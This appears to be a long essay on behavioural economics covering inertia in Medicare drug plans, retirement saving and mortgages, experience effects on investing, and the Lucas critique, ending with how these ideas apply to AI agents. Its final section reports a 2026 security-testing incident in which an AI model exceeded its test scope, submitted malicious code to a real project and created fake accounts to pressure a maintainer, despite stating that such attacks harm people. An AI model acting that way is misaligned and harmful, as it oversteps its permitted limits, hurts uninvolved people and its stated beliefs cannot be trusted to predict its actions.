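Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people, provides the changing stakes that this test requires. It offers drug coverage through private plans and gives poor people a subsidy that makes several plans free. For them, the plans differ mainly in which drugs they cover. A new member who doesn't choose a plan gets one of the free ones at random and can change it in any month.

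Brot-Goldberg, Layton and colleagues (2023), in *The Behavioral Foundations of Default Effects*, found that 84% of new members accepted the plan Medicare randomly assigned them, and that after five years only 45% had ever chosen a plan themselves. When a plan's premium rose above the subsidy, Medicare moved the plan's passive members to another random plan. The share of people changing plans then jumped from almost zero to 97%, although some could have kept the old plan by actively choosing it and paying as little as $2 a month.

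The new plan sometimes covered few of the drugs a person had been taking. People assigned one of the worst-fitting plans cut their drug consumption by 12.6%, compared with 4.3% for those with better matches. Yet people assigned their worst-fitting plan were only 2.3 percentage points more likely to choose their own plan than those assigned their best. Even when the potential loss was close to 30%, fewer than 10% opted out.

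To explain this with switching costs alone, Brot-Goldberg and colleagues would have to assume that 3.4% of people had no cost, 92.4% had a cost above $1,040, and hardly anyone was in between. That split is implausible. Also, if each person's cost were fixed, about 4% would choose actively under some random assignments and not under others, but 26.5% of people whose plans closed more than once did so. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues estimate that about two thirds of the variation in attention comes from passing events in a person's life and one third from lasting differences between people.

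Rational inattention can partly explain the pattern, because someone who hasn't looked at a new plan doesn't know how bad it is, so at first its quality can't affect the decision to look. But people presumably found out when they next tried to collect a prescription, and the pattern lasted at least two years. Some may have switched to a covered drug that worked as well, which would make their losses smaller than the fall in drug spending suggests.

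### Retirement saving

In 2001 Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea published an influential study of automatic enrolment, in which a firm puts new employees into its retirement plan unless they opt out. Automatic enrolment greatly increases the share of employees who save. If people would otherwise have gone for years without a pension, inertia must have been costing them a lot.

Later work finds smaller effects because employees who are not enrolled automatically catch up over time. In one comparison in NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*, about a quarter of employees hired before automatic enrolment were saving after a month, and about 80% after 20 months.

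Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, studied nine firms that introduced automatic enrolment, auto-escalation (which raises the savings rate each year unless the employee objects), or both. They compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. Extrapolating from the first year, as early studies did, gives a rise in saving of 2.6% of income, but the long-run estimate is 0.6%. For someone earning $50,000, that is $300 a year instead of $1,300.

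Only 40% of employees at firms with automatic escalation accepted the first increase. Many employees left before they had fully earned their employer's contributions, and those who left withdrew 42% of their balances as cash. The long-run figure assumes people behave the same way in their next job, and nine firms are a small sample. At the higher acceptance rates reported by the pension manager Vanguard, automatic enrolment and escalation together add 1.1% of income.

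Choi and colleagues also describe work by Taha Choukhmane in which a switching cost of only $250 explains why employees are slow to join or leave a plan. New employees gain little from joining at once if they may leave the job before the employer's contributions become theirs. Counting those contributions in full would overestimate what people lose by waiting, and therefore the cost of switching.

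### Where inertia is cheap

Retirement saving comes closest to supporting the claim that outdated choices cost little. A person who saves somewhat too little has more to spend now and can make up for it later. Near the best savings rate, the loss from a small error is second-order, and Choukhmane's estimate suggests that a modest cost of acting is enough to explain why people delay changing their rate.

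Mortgages don't have this protection. Once rates have fallen, the overpayment is proportional to the gap between the old rate and the new one, as it was for the firm that kept using the more expensive carrier. On the average Danish mortgage of 983,000 kroner, each percentage point of that gap costs about 6,600 kroner a year after tax relief. With a gap of one point, the savings from refinancing cover the average fee in 11 months, and the fee plus the average psychological cost in two and a half years. The average Danish loss is modest, at 0.58% of income, but it recurs every year and falls most heavily on people with the least money.

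In some of these cases, people act sooner when more is at stake, but only a little. The Chicago borrowers who accepted the 2011 offer saved an average of $24,500 in interest, while the median non-responder gave up $17,700. Danish households refinanced more often as the gain grew, up to about 1.25 points past the threshold. Beyond that they refinanced less often, probably because most of the households with the largest unclaimed gains were ones that rarely looked. Medicare members barely responded to the stakes.

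Responses were much stronger in the laboratory experiments. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues suggest that asking people to make a decision in an experiment is enough to focus their attention on it. Dean and Neligh's participants had the coloured balls on a screen in front of them, but few people have their mortgage rate in front of them in the same way.

### What gets people to act

Reminder letters from the Chicago lender persuaded a minority of households to refinance: 16%, 24% and 13% of recipients in three successive rounds. In the last round, the researchers tested three versions of the letter, including one that stated the monthly and lifetime savings. They found no difference, but fewer than ten households refinanced in each group, so the test could have detected only a very large effect. Twelve of the 32 people in the phone survey said they would welcome a call from a loan officer, which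 suggests that some wanted the new loan but needed someone else to take the first step.

Defaults have much larger effects on what people end up with, so a careless default is dangerous. Medicare's random reassignment protected people from a premium but left many with worse coverage for their drugs. The results favour defaults based on each person's needs over defaults meant to shock people into choosing, since even a bad plan seldom prompted a choice.

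Andersen and colleagues simulated automatic refinancing, which nobody in the Danish study had tried. They cut interest rates enough to put 90% of households past their thresholds. With automatic refinancing, all of those households got the lower rate immediately. If people were always awake but had the estimated psychological costs, just over 60% would refinance at once. Waking half of the sleeping households raised refinancing much more than refunding the fixed part of the fee did, including among the old and the poor. This assumes that households reached by a campaign respond like any other awake household. Most recipients ignored the Chicago letters, which suggests that waking people is harder than the simulation implies.

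Helping individuals choose better can also make a market work worse. When an insurance plan charges everyone the same premium, healthy members help pay for sick ones. In Handel's simulations, policies that reduced inertia led employees to make better choices for themselves but substantially worsened adverse selection, in which sicker people gather in the most generous plan and drive up its price. Inertia had held that price down by keeping some healthier employees in the plan, even though they were overpaying.

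## Do early experiences have lasting effects on beliefs and risk-taking?

Some people in the mortgage and drug-plan studies were persistently slower to act than others. People also differ persistently in how much financial risk they take, and this seems to be partly because they lived through different economic conditions. The extra weight people give to events they lived through is called an experience effect. Under standard theory, this effect should not exist, because someone who was alive in 1931 knows no more about that year's stock returns than someone who looks them up.

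### Stock returns over a lifetime

In *Depression Babies*, Malmendier and Nagel (2011) looked for experience effects in 1960–2007 data from the Survey of Consumer Finances, which asks US households about their savings and investments. For each household, they averaged stock returns over the person's life so far. People with low averages said they were less willing to take financial risks. They were also less likely to own stocks and more pessimistic about future returns, and those who did own stocks put less of their money into them. People who had lived through low bond returns were less likely to own bonds.

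The average gives some years more weight than others. For a person with n years of experience, the return from j years ago has the weight

(n + 1 − j)^λ / A

where A makes the weights add up to 1. If λ is zero, every year counts equally, and if it is positive, recent years count for more. Malmendier and Nagel chose the λ that best explained people's investments, which was about 1.3.

With that value, last year's return has a weight of 10.9% for a 20-year-old and 3.8% for a 60-year-old. Suppose stocks fall by 40% in a year when they would normally have gained 7%. That 47-point shortfall lowers the younger person's average by 5.1 points and the older person's by 1.8. A crash should therefore put young people off stocks more than it does old people.

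Age, date and year of birth are hard to separate, because any two determine the third. Malmendier and Nagel let every age and every survey year have its own effect. The year effects absorb whatever touches everyone at the same time, such as high share prices, and the age effects absorb what people tend to do at a given stage of life. Their estimates therefore rely on how the gap between young and old changes over time. In the early 1960s, older Americans had lived through the crash of 1929, while young adults had mostly known the postwar boom. By about 1980, young adults had mostly known the poor returns of the 1970s. If only age mattered, the gap in stock ownership between young and old would have been the same on both dates.

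Malmendier, Pouzo and Vanasco (2020), in *Investor experiences and financial market dynamics*, repeated and extended this analysis. They found that differences between generations in stock ownership, and in the share of savings held in stocks, follow differences in the returns they have experienced. Investors also traded more when the generations' experiences differed more, as one would expect if they disagreed about what stocks were worth.

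Hard times also change people's circumstances, and the effects can be mistaken for a change in beliefs or willingness to take risks. Someone who left school in a slump may have earned less ever since and so have less money to risk. Researchers control for income and wealth, but they can't measure every such consequence.

### Inflation over a lifetime

Malmendier and Nagel (2016), in *Learning from Inflation Experiences*, applied the same idea to inflation, using 57 years of answers to the University of Michigan's consumer survey. The people in their model revise their forecasts after each surprise, by a fraction that shrinks with age:

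fraction = θ / (number of quarters lived)

A θ of 1 would give equal weight to every quarter of a person's life. The estimated value is about 3, so recent inflation counts for more. A 20-year-old, who has lived 80 quarters, revises their forecast by 3.8% of an inflation surprise, while a 60-year-old revises by 1.3%. If both are estimating average inflation and it comes in four percentage points higher than they expected, the 20-year-old raises their estimate by 0.15 points that quarter and the 60-year-old by 0.05. Over a decade of such surprises, their forecasts become very different. This explains much of the disagreement between young and old in the 1970s. People's inflation experiences also help to predict whether they choose fixed-rate mortgages.

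The courier with a two-bit memory also gave more weight to recent days, but the weight on each new day soon stopped falling. In Malmendier and Nagel's model, the weight on each new experience keeps falling throughout a person's life, so new experiences change older people's beliefs less than younger people's.

### What the studies have in common

*Experience Effects in Finance* (Malmendier, 2021) identifies four regularities in this and later work. One is that the effects last for years or decades. For example, people who lived through the 2008 financial and housing crisis have remained less likely to buy a home. Another is that recent experiences count for more than early ones.

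The third is that an experience affects only its own domain. Bad stock returns keep people out of stocks and bad bond returns keep them out of bonds, but Malmendier and Nagel found no sign that stock returns affect investment in bonds, or the reverse. Economists don't yet know where the boundaries between domains lie, such as whether the brain groups bank shares with other shares or with banks.

The fourth regularity is that facts learned other than through experience don't remove the effect, even among experts. Members of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee have access to excellent forecasts, but their own inflation forecasts still lean towards the inflation they have lived through. This is a problem for any account that explains the effect only by a lack of information.

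Malmendier suggests that the cause is physical. Connections between neurons strengthen with use and weaken without it, so living through a crash would change the brain in a way that reading about one does not. This explanation is compatible with all four regularities but fits them only loosely, and Malmendier admits that tying molecular evidence to financial choices is daring.

The effects may also depend on how people grew up. Cordes and Dierkes (2017), in *About depression babies and red diaper babies*, found that economic growth over a person's lifetime predicted stock ownership among people raised in West Germany but not among those raised in communist East Germany, who had known a market economy only since 1989.

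### An investor with eleven options

These formulas describe how people weight the past but don't explain why. Barberis and Jin derive a similar pattern from the two kinds of learning that Daw and colleagues described in the brain. Each year, the investor in their model chooses what share of their wealth to hold in stocks, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%, and keeps the rest in a safe asset that earns nothing.

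The model-free part stores a value for each of the eleven allocations and updates these values by Q-learning, with the portfolio's return as the reward. It has no model of how portfolios work, so it cannot calculate what a different allocation would have earned. It therefore updates only the value of the allocation the investor has just tried and, to a smaller extent, the values of neighbouring allocations.

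Barberis and Jin follow one simulated investor through the first few years. All eleven values start at zero, and the investor happens to choose a 70% allocation. The market falls by 17.4%, so the value of 70% drops to −0.065, and the values of 60% and 80% drop to −0.015. The investor moves to 30%, the market rises by 18.3%, and the value of 30% rises to 0.027. Four years after the first loss, the value of 70% is still exactly −0.065, although the market has since had two good years. That value is out of date, like the stored value of a depot the delivery agent has stopped visiting.

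The model-based part learns about the market instead of about its own choices. Each year it assigns a fixed probability to the latest return and scales down the probabilities of all earlier ones. With a learning rate of 0.5, the latest return gets a probability of a half, the one before it a quarter and the one before that an eighth. It then uses these probabilities to calculate the value of each of the eleven allocations. The investor takes a weighted sum of the two parts' values and usually picks an allocation with a high total.

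Both the model-based and model-free parts lead investors to hold more stocks after good returns. The model-based part does so because stocks now look better. The model-free part rewards small holdings as well as large ones when the market rises, but large holdings earn a larger reward. If the market gains 20%, the reward is 0.148 for an investor with 80% in stocks and 0.039 for one with 20%, so on average a good year increases holdings.

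Barberis and Jin simulated 300,000 investors for 30 years under each of 150 combinations of settings and measured how much each past return affected their final holdings. At the average rate of decline, a return's influence halved in less than a year under model-based learning and in about ten years under model-free learning. Model-free learning is slower because an allocation's value changes little until the investor tries that allocation or one close to it, so the value still reflects how the market was doing the last time they did.

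Returns from before the investor entered the market have no effect on the model-free part, because they never gave the investor a reward. Some brain evidence supports this. In an experiment that Barberis and Jin cite, people played slot machines and also watched others play. The usual prediction-error signal appeared in the striatum, a region involved in learning from reward, only when participants played themselves.

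The simulated investors show an experience effect. For a group that entered the market 15 years ago, the return in its first year has much more influence than the return in the year before it entered. When Barberis and Jin switched off model-free learning, this jump in influence disappeared under all 120 combinations of settings they tried.

### Saying one thing and holding another

If somebody asks this investor what stocks will earn next year, the answer can come only from the model-based part, because the model-free part contains no forecast. The answer will therefore follow the last year or two of returns, while the investor's holdings also depend on returns from long ago.

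Real investors show a similar pattern. Barberis and Jin fitted Malmendier and Nagel's formula to Gallup surveys of investors' expectations between 1996 and 2011 and estimated a λ of about 37, compared with 1.3 for holdings. The table compares the weights for a person with 30 years of experience.

| Returns from | Weight in holdings (λ = 1.3) | Weight in stated expectations (λ = 37) |
|---|---|---|
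| Last year | 7% | 72% |
| The last three years | 21% | 98% |
| More than ten years ago | 40% | almost 0% |

Investors also act only weakly on what they say they expect. In a 2021 study, Giglio and colleagues surveyed clients of the fund manager Vanguard. Those who expected stocks to return one percentage point more held only about one percentage point more of their money in them. In the standard formula, the share in stocks is the expected return above the safe rate, divided by the product of the variance of returns and the investor's risk aversion. With a volatility of 20% and a typical textbook risk aversion of 4, one extra point of expected return should raise the share by about six points. Barberis and Jin's model comes close to the observed figure when the investor gives its two parts equal weight.

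Such an investor has an up-to-date belief but an outdated decision rule. If an AI agent had the same mismatch, asking it what it believes would be a poor way to predict what it will do.

The gap between 37 and 1.3 is probably too large, though, because the Gallup figures cover only 15 years and average over all investors, which hides differences between generations. Malmendier and Nagel found that people with bad experiences were more pessimistic about future returns. Barberis and Jin's model can't produce that result, because all its investors learn about the market from the same 30 or more years of history, whenever they started investing. The model also can't explain inflation forecasts, which depend on a person's age and history even though forecasting inflation for a survey earns no reward. Model-free learning may partly explain which investments people hold, but something else must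 shape their beliefs.

### Sticking with what worked

Households seldom change how much they hold in stocks. In Barberis and Jin's simulations, investors who used only model-based learning kept the same allocation from one year to the next slightly more than 10% of the time, compared with about 40% for those who used only model-free learning. Model-free investors try a few allocations and stay with one that happens to do well. During a boom, model-free learning gives someone with 20% in stocks no reason to change, because that allocation has been paying off, while model-based learning favors holding more.

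Luck in the early years also makes investors differ from one another. Investors who use only model-free learning end up with holdings about as widely spread as those who use only model-based learning, although they all have the same goal and model-free learning doesn't use beliefs.

Inattention could produce inertia too, so Barberis and Jin built three versions of the model with inattentive investors who don't use model-free learning. In the first, investors always update their beliefs but adjust their holdings only in some years, chosen at random. In the second, they adjust only when the gain from doing so exceeds a fixed cost, as in menu-cost models of pricing. In the third, they update neither beliefs nor holdings in the years when they are inattentive. In all three versions, holdings can adjust slowly and depend on returns from the distant past.

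The versions with inattentive investors mispredict how much weight investors give to returns around the time they start investing. Investors pay attention when they first invest, so they take full account of the return just before they entered. A year later they may not be paying attention, so the first return they experience tends to count for less. The evidence on experience effects suggests the opposite. Investors in the third version also act too strongly on their beliefs. When they pay attention in one year out of ten, their holdings rise by about 1.8 points for each extra point of expected return, compared with 0.7 in the first version and about 1 in the Vanguard data.

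This comparison is useful but a little unfair to inattention, because Barberis and Jin's investors are inattentive at random. Investors in Sims's theory choose what to notice, and might well look more closely at a market once they have money in it.

Barberis and Jin's model has several adjustable settings. To check that it couldn't fit just any data, they compared its fit to the real data with its fit to 100,000 artificial data sets. The error was about 25 times smaller for the real data. But they generated the artificial data from random curves, many of which no sensible theory would produce, so the test is not very demanding. When they estimated the settings from investors' beliefs and holdings, the model-free part got a weight of 62%.

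A well-known laboratory experiment from 2011 produced a similar number. Participants chose between two options, each of which usually led to its own pair of prizes but sometimes led to the other's. Suppose a participant picks the first option, reaches the second option's pair by chance and wins. A model-free learner will pick the first option again because it led to a win, while a planner will switch to the second because it leads to that pair more often. Participants did some of each, with a weight of about 60% on model-free learning. Critics suggest that they were instead switching between different mental models of the game.

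### Beliefs, tastes or memories

Economists disagree about whether experiences change people's beliefs about returns, their taste for risk, or the memories that come to mind when they decide. Model-free learning is another possible explanation, and it involves none of these. In *Behavioral Finance at 40*, a lecture on the state of the field, Barberis (2025) still lists whether beliefs lead investors to chase past returns as an open question.

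Malmendier favours starting with beliefs as the explanation, because almost every study of experience effects that measures beliefs finds that they change. A general change in risk aversion fits the evidence less well. If a stock market crash made people more averse to risk, it should also put them off risky bonds, but the effects seem to stay within one domain. Malmendier and Nagel's respondents did say they were less willing to take financial risks, but they may have been thinking about stocks, so their answers may partly reflect their beliefs.

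The memory explanation relies on recall by similarity, as when the courier thinks of other bad days after a bad one. *A Retrieved-Context Theory of Financial Decisions* (Wachter and Kahana, 2024) adds that the circumstances of the remembered event then become linked to the new one. In this way, a distant crash can affect a person's choices even if they have gradually updated their beliefs ever since. Wachter and Kahana use the theory to explain the effects of early experiences, the occurrence of financial crises and the influence of fear on investment.

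These explanations make different predictions about the same people:

- If experiences work only through beliefs, two people with the same expectations, income and tastes should hold the same amount of stocks, whatever their histories.
- If memories matter, the influence of an old crash should depend on current conditions. It should be weak in calm years and return when prices fall.
- If model-free learning matters, it should make a difference what each person held at the time. Take two people who lived through the same boom, one with 20% of their money in stocks and the other with 80%. An ordinary experience effect would push both towards more stocks, but a model-free learner who did well with 20% would be content to stay there.

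Barberis and Jin worked out how to run the last test. For each allocation an investor has tried, they add up the returns that followed and predict that the investor will choose the allocation with the highest total. In simulated data, this works only when investors use model-free learning. They have not tried it on real investors because it requires records of the same people's holdings and returns over many years.

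Their theory is also narrower than the evidence. Malmendier and Nagel counted returns from all the years of a person's life, including years when the person was a child or owned no stocks. A model-free learner can't learn from the returns in those years, so any effect they have must come from some other process.

Researchers have tested the memory explanation more directly. According to Barberis, a 2024 survey of investors in China by Jiang, Liu, Peng and Yan found that they mostly recalled recent and dramatic market episodes, and that good returns made them more likely to recall earlier good ones. VoxChina's *Investor Memory and Biased Beliefs* reports that investors remember their past more favourably when the market rises and then expect too much from it, and that the reverse happens when it falls. A survey alone cannot easily show whether good memories cause optimism or optimism causes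 good memories, since people who feel optimistic for some other reason may also remember their successes. Experiments by Enke, Schwerter and Zimmermann, published in 2024, help because the researchers controlled what people saw. They also found that cues remind people of similar events and make them overreact to news.

The explanations could all be partly right. Memory explains why beliefs depend on a person's own history, which model-free learning can't explain. Model-free learning explains holdings that don't reflect those beliefs.

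### How long an early experience lasts

The estimates imply that the effect of a bad decade fades slowly, although the name "Depression babies" suggests that it lasts for life. With a λ of 1.3, a crash at the age of 20 initially has a weight of 10.9% in a person's experienced return. This weight falls to 4.4% at 30, 2.3% at 40 and 0.9% at 60. If every year counted equally, it would still be 1.7% at 60. A crash at the age of 10 has a weight of only 0.4% at 60, so a 47-point shortfall in that year lowers the average by less than 0.2 points.

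A run of bad years has a stronger lasting effect than a single crash, and even a small effect can matter when a whole generation shares it. According to NBER's *Depression Babies and Risk-Taking* (2009), a summary of an early version of the stock study, the effect of early investing experiences fades very slowly. Malmendier describes it as an imprint that new experiences gradually alter.

That process needs new experiences, which people can avoid. In Malmendier and Nagel's formula, a person who owns no stocks still learns from the market's good years. Model-free learning doesn't allow for this, because someone who holds no stocks earns the same safe return whatever the market does. Such a person would return to stocks only by experimenting or through the model-based part of their decision-making.

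The influence of old experiences may also fade less completely than the formula implies if similar events bring back memories of them. The renewed attention to prices in the euro area after war broke out in Iran may be an example. In Wachter and Kahana's theory, a reminder restores an old experience's influence, which a formula with fixed weights doesn't allow.

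## Can past behaviour predict an agent, human or AI, after conditions change?

Malmendier and Nagel's formula uses the returns a person has lived through to predict how much of their money is in stocks. Such forecasts assume that people will keep responding to events as they have so far. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that this assumption fails when a government changes its policy, which is often when forecasts are needed.

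Economists at the time used large statistical models to predict the effects of new policies. The equations described how households spend and firms invest, and the numbers in them came from past behaviour. Lucas pointed out that these numbers reflect people's decision rules, and that the best rule depends on what people expect to happen. If a new policy changes their expectations, it also changes their best rule, and the old numbers no longer apply. Economists call this argument the Lucas critique.

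### A household after a reform

Suppose a household spends as much as it could keep spending for ever, given its savings and the income it expects. Its income sometimes departs from the usual level, and a share ρ of each departure carries over to the next year. An unexpected dollar this year therefore brings ρ dollars next year, ρ² the year after, and so on. At an interest rate of r, all this extra income is worth (1 + r)/(1 + r − ρ) dollars today. Spending an extra dollar every year for ever costs (1 + r)/r dollars today. Dividing the first amount by the second gives the best rise in yearly spending for each dollar of surprise income:

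r / (1 + r − ρ)

If the interest rate is 4%, the household should spend 29 cents more when ρ is 0.9 but only 7 cents more when ρ is 0.5, because the extra income fades sooner.

An economist who studies the household while ρ is 0.9 will find that it spends 29 cents of each surprise dollar. Suppose a reform then makes it easier to change jobs, so good and bad years don't last as long and ρ falls to 0.5. The economist's equation still predicts 29 cents. If the household re-optimizes, that forecast is nearly four times the actual amount, and more data from before the reform would not have corrected it.

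But if the household keeps its stored rule, it goes on spending 29 cents and the forecast is right. The Lucas critique therefore applies to agents that rethink their rules when conditions change. An agent that keeps an outdated rule is easier to predict, even though it is making a mistake.

The mistake costs the household very little. After a surprise of $1,000, it raises its spending by $286. Its income then falls faster than it expects, so it cuts the extra spending to $171 in the second year, $114 in the third and eventually $57. The best plan was to spend an extra $74 every year. For a household that spends $50,000 a year and has a risk aversion of 2, the error is equivalent to losing about $1.20, so it has almost no reason to rethink its rule. But if surprise income across the country came to $100 billion, the choice between the two rules would change first-year spending by $21 billion,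 so a forecaster needs to know whether households will rethink.

### When firms expect a tax credit to end

In the household example the old equation predicts too large a response, but in Lucas's calculation for a tax credit on new equipment the predicted response is too small. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effects of such credits by assuming that firms expected them to be permanent, but governments often use them temporarily to get firms to invest during a slump.

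Suppose a firm needs a 14% return on its money and buys a $100 machine that loses 15% of its value each year. If we ignore taxes on profit, using the machine costs the firm $29 a year. A permanent 10% credit lowers the machine's price to $90 and the yearly cost to $26.10.

Suppose the credit lasts one year at a time and comes back after five years on average. While it is available, the firm pays $90 for a machine that will be worth $85 once the credit ends, so a year's use costs only $17.60. While it is unavailable, a year's use costs $30.70, because the credit's return would lower the value of machines the firm already owns. Introducing the credit therefore reduces the yearly cost by $13.10 instead of $2.90, and the effect on investment is about 4.5 times what Hall and Jorgenson's method implies. If firms expected the credit to come and go every year, the effect would be about seven times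 what the method implies. Lucas thought the true ratios would be somewhat smaller, because firms take time to adjust.

The best-known case is the Phillips curve, the historical tendency for unemployment to be lower when inflation is higher. Ljungqvist's *Lucas Critique* (2018) calls it a mistake to treat this pattern as a trade-off that governments could exploit. In Lucas's model, sellers see the price in their own market but not the general price level. When their price rises more than they expected, they produce more, because their goods may have become more valuable compared with others. If sellers expect inflation of 2% and get 4%, output rises. If the government then aims for 4% every year, sellers come to expect 4% and the extra output disappears.

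How strongly sellers respond also depends on volatility. If the general price level has the same variance as the relative price in one market, sellers treat half of a price surprise as a change in the relative value of their goods. If the variance of the general price level then quadruples, they treat only a fifth of a surprise as a relative change. An economist who estimated the response before the increase would predict a response two and a half times as large as the actual one.

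### How much the critique has mattered

Lucas accepted that the big models forecast well over short periods. Forecasters kept re-estimating their equations and correcting for recent errors. He thought the equations drifted partly because people were slowly adapting their rules, and a forecaster can follow a slow drift without understanding it. But following the drift doesn't help to predict the effect of an untried policy.

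Estrella and Fuhrer, in *Are "Deep" Parameters Stable?*, treat the critique's practical importance as a hypothesis to test. The Federal Reserve changed how it set interest rates over the last decades of the twentieth century, so equations that ignore people's expectations should have broken down, but statistical tests often found that they hadn't. *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models* explains that the policy changes were modest and that such equations respond little to changes of that size. In the household example, a reform that lowered ρ from 0.9 to 0.88 would reduce the best response from 29 cents to 25, which would be hard to detect in noisy data.

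Lubik and Surico (2010), in *The Lucas critique and the stability of empirical models*, think the tests missed changes in the size of the equations' random errors. They simulated an economy with sticky prices in which the central bank changed its policy about as much as the Federal Reserve had. The change altered both the equations' coefficients and the size of these errors. Once they allowed for the changing errors, they found that the critique matters in real data.

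Many economists responded to Lucas by building models on features that policy should not affect, such as people's tastes and firms' technology. Hurtado, in *DSGE Models and the Lucas Critique*, finds that most of the estimated parameters in such a model drift too. The drift need not mean that people's tastes are changing, because leaving something important out of the model can also produce it. Either way, a single estimate of an agent's goals may not be enough to predict its behaviour under new conditions.

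Marcellino and Salmon (2002), in *Robust Decision Theory and the Lucas Critique*, object to the theory behind the critique. They argue that a fully rational household would know that governments change policy and would allow for this when choosing its rule, so it would not need to choose again. They also argue that people may prefer robust rules, which work reasonably well under many conditions, to rules that are best under one.

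For example, without knowing ρ, a household could treat every dollar above its usual income as a one-off and raise its yearly spending by just under 4 cents, the amount that the dollar can support forever. It would respond too slowly to lasting changes in income, but it would respond to a surprise in the same way before and after the reform, so the old data would predict its response correctly. Marcellino and Salmon's argument is theoretical and does not measure how many people follow such rules.

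### When the policy itself makes people think

Ilut and Valchev raise a different problem for policymakers who want to exploit people's habits. In one of their simulations, a policy makes people less sure what to do, so they deliberate and largely abandon their habits, which makes the policy much less effective.

Suppose households habitually spend 30% of any windfall, although spending 5% would be better. A government that wants to boost spending sends everyone $1,000 and expects each household to spend $300. If the payment is unusual enough to make half of them think carefully and spend $50 instead, average spending is $175. The households' beliefs about future income have not changed, so an economist who looked only for changes in incentives would not have predicted the shortfall.

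A forecast therefore needs to include the share of people who rethink. If that share is m, the average response is

(1 − m) × old response + m × new best response

If m were 0.3, households would spend 22 cents of a surprise dollar after the reform that lowered ρ to 0.5. Lucas's argument assumes that m is close to 1, while the older forecasting models assumed that it was 0. The evidence on mortgages and drug plans suggests that m is often low and varies with life events unrelated to the decision.

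### What rethinking costs an AI agent

The same formula applies to AI agents, but their costs take different forms. A language model reads and writes tokens, which are short pieces of text, and many models write out their reasoning before they act. A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and in most deployed systems use does not change them.

| Economic quantity | Counterpart in an AI agent | When it can change | Who usually bears the cost |
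|---|---|---|---|
| Effort of thinking | Reasoning tokens | At any step | The user or firm that pays for tokens and waits for the answer |
| Attention | Opening files and checking facts with tools | During a task | The same user or firm |
| Memory | Notes saved from earlier sessions | Whenever the agent or a person edits them | The same user or firm |
| Menu cost | Redoing work built around an earlier choice | During a task, though it may take long | The user |
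| Stored decision rule | Trained weights | Only when the developer retrains the model | The developer |

An agent with fixed weights can still re-optimize. If the prompt contains a new fact, the model can reason its way to a new action within seconds, much faster than a household reconsiders its mortgage. But the weights determine how likely the model is to reason about the fact and how much the result affects what it does. The habit of rethinking is also a stored rule, and it can fit new conditions poorly.

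A person who saves effort by not rethinking usually bears the loss from an outdated choice. With AI agents, one party may pay for the thinking and another bear the loss. Suppose checking whether a saved note is still correct costs 2 cents. There is a 0.1% chance per task that the note becomes outdated, and using an outdated note loses $1 on each task. If c is the cost of a check, h the chance of a change and L the loss, the best number of tasks between checks is

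n = √(2c/(hL))

This gives a check about every 6 tasks. If the firm that runs the agent pays for the checks but bears only 10 cents of each dollar lost, it does best by checking every 20 tasks, and its customers bear most of the extra losses.

Under the formula, an agent that allocates its effort well should check ten times as often if the loss from an outdated note rises from 1 cent to $1, or about every 6 tasks instead of every 63. It should check twice as often if changes become four times as frequent. Under Ilut and Valchev's theory, an agent should also think more in unfamiliar situations, so outdated behaviour should last longest in situations that look familiar.

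There is little reason to expect a language model to follow these predictions exactly. It doesn't pay for its own tokens, and a user's losses affect its behaviour only to the extent that training has taught it to act as if they mattered. A model might reason for longer when a prompt contains words such as "critical", because those words appeared with difficult tasks in training, but not respond to the amount of money involved.

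### Giving an agent new facts

The simplest change in conditions is one that happens after a model's training has ended. Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2025), in *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models*, studied this with GPT-3.5, whose training data ended in September 2021, before the surge in British inflation. They had it answer the Bank of England's household survey in the role of each real respondent, using details such as age, income and housing. The prompt also included recent price rises, which in February 2023 were 17% for food, 9.8% for restaurants, 88% for energy and 5% for everything else. Between 1989 and the end of the model's training data, food inflation had averaged 2.4% and energy inflation 4.2%.

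GPT-3.5's answers matched the survey averages and official statistics fairly well over short horizons. It also gave food prices too much weight, as people do. The prompt supplied the facts missing from its outdated training, so its answers were not out of date.

The result is less impressive than it sounds, partly because Anesti and colleagues had adjusted the randomness of the model's answers on an earlier round of the survey to match the spread of people's answers. The match with individual respondents was also weak. Anesti and colleagues conclude that the model lacked a consistent understanding of consumer price inflation. Energy made up about 4% of household spending in the index, so an 88% rise in energy prices adds 3.6 points to overall inflation. A model that doesn't reliably make such calculations can use new facts and still reach poor answers. The model also had nothing to gain or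 lose in the survey, and no earlier choice of its own to give up.

Ye's test of tool use is closer to the case of an outdated rule, because the agents had already settled into ways of working when the reliable tools changed. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro did almost equally well in runs without a change, so those runs would not have predicted the gap of 21 percentage points between them after a change.

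A sudden tool failure is unfamiliar, so Ilut and Valchev's agent would probably have stopped to think. All the models could see the failures, but Ye's instruction to switch helped DeepSeek V4 Pro and not MiMo-V2.5. So the models evidently differed in what made them reconsider or in what they did when they tried.

### Told that the target is real

A much more serious case comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. In July 2026 it gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to obtain a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI deliberately tests models under permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled, according to its *Incident Report*. Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations, according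 to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Because there were so few runs, the model's true rate in this test could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%.

In the worst case, as AISI (2026) describes it, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI says no harm resulted. Its researchers then replayed the scenario in simulation to find out why the model did this. Telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real person who was not part of the test did not lower its attack rate.

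This looks like an agent with correct beliefs and a decision rule that doesn't use them. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) strengthens that impression. Mythos 5 frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar results, though Mythos 5 was the most prominent case. If Mythos 5 practised on simulated networks during training, where attacking any system that led to the flag was harmless and earned a reward, it may have carried the habit over to a real network.

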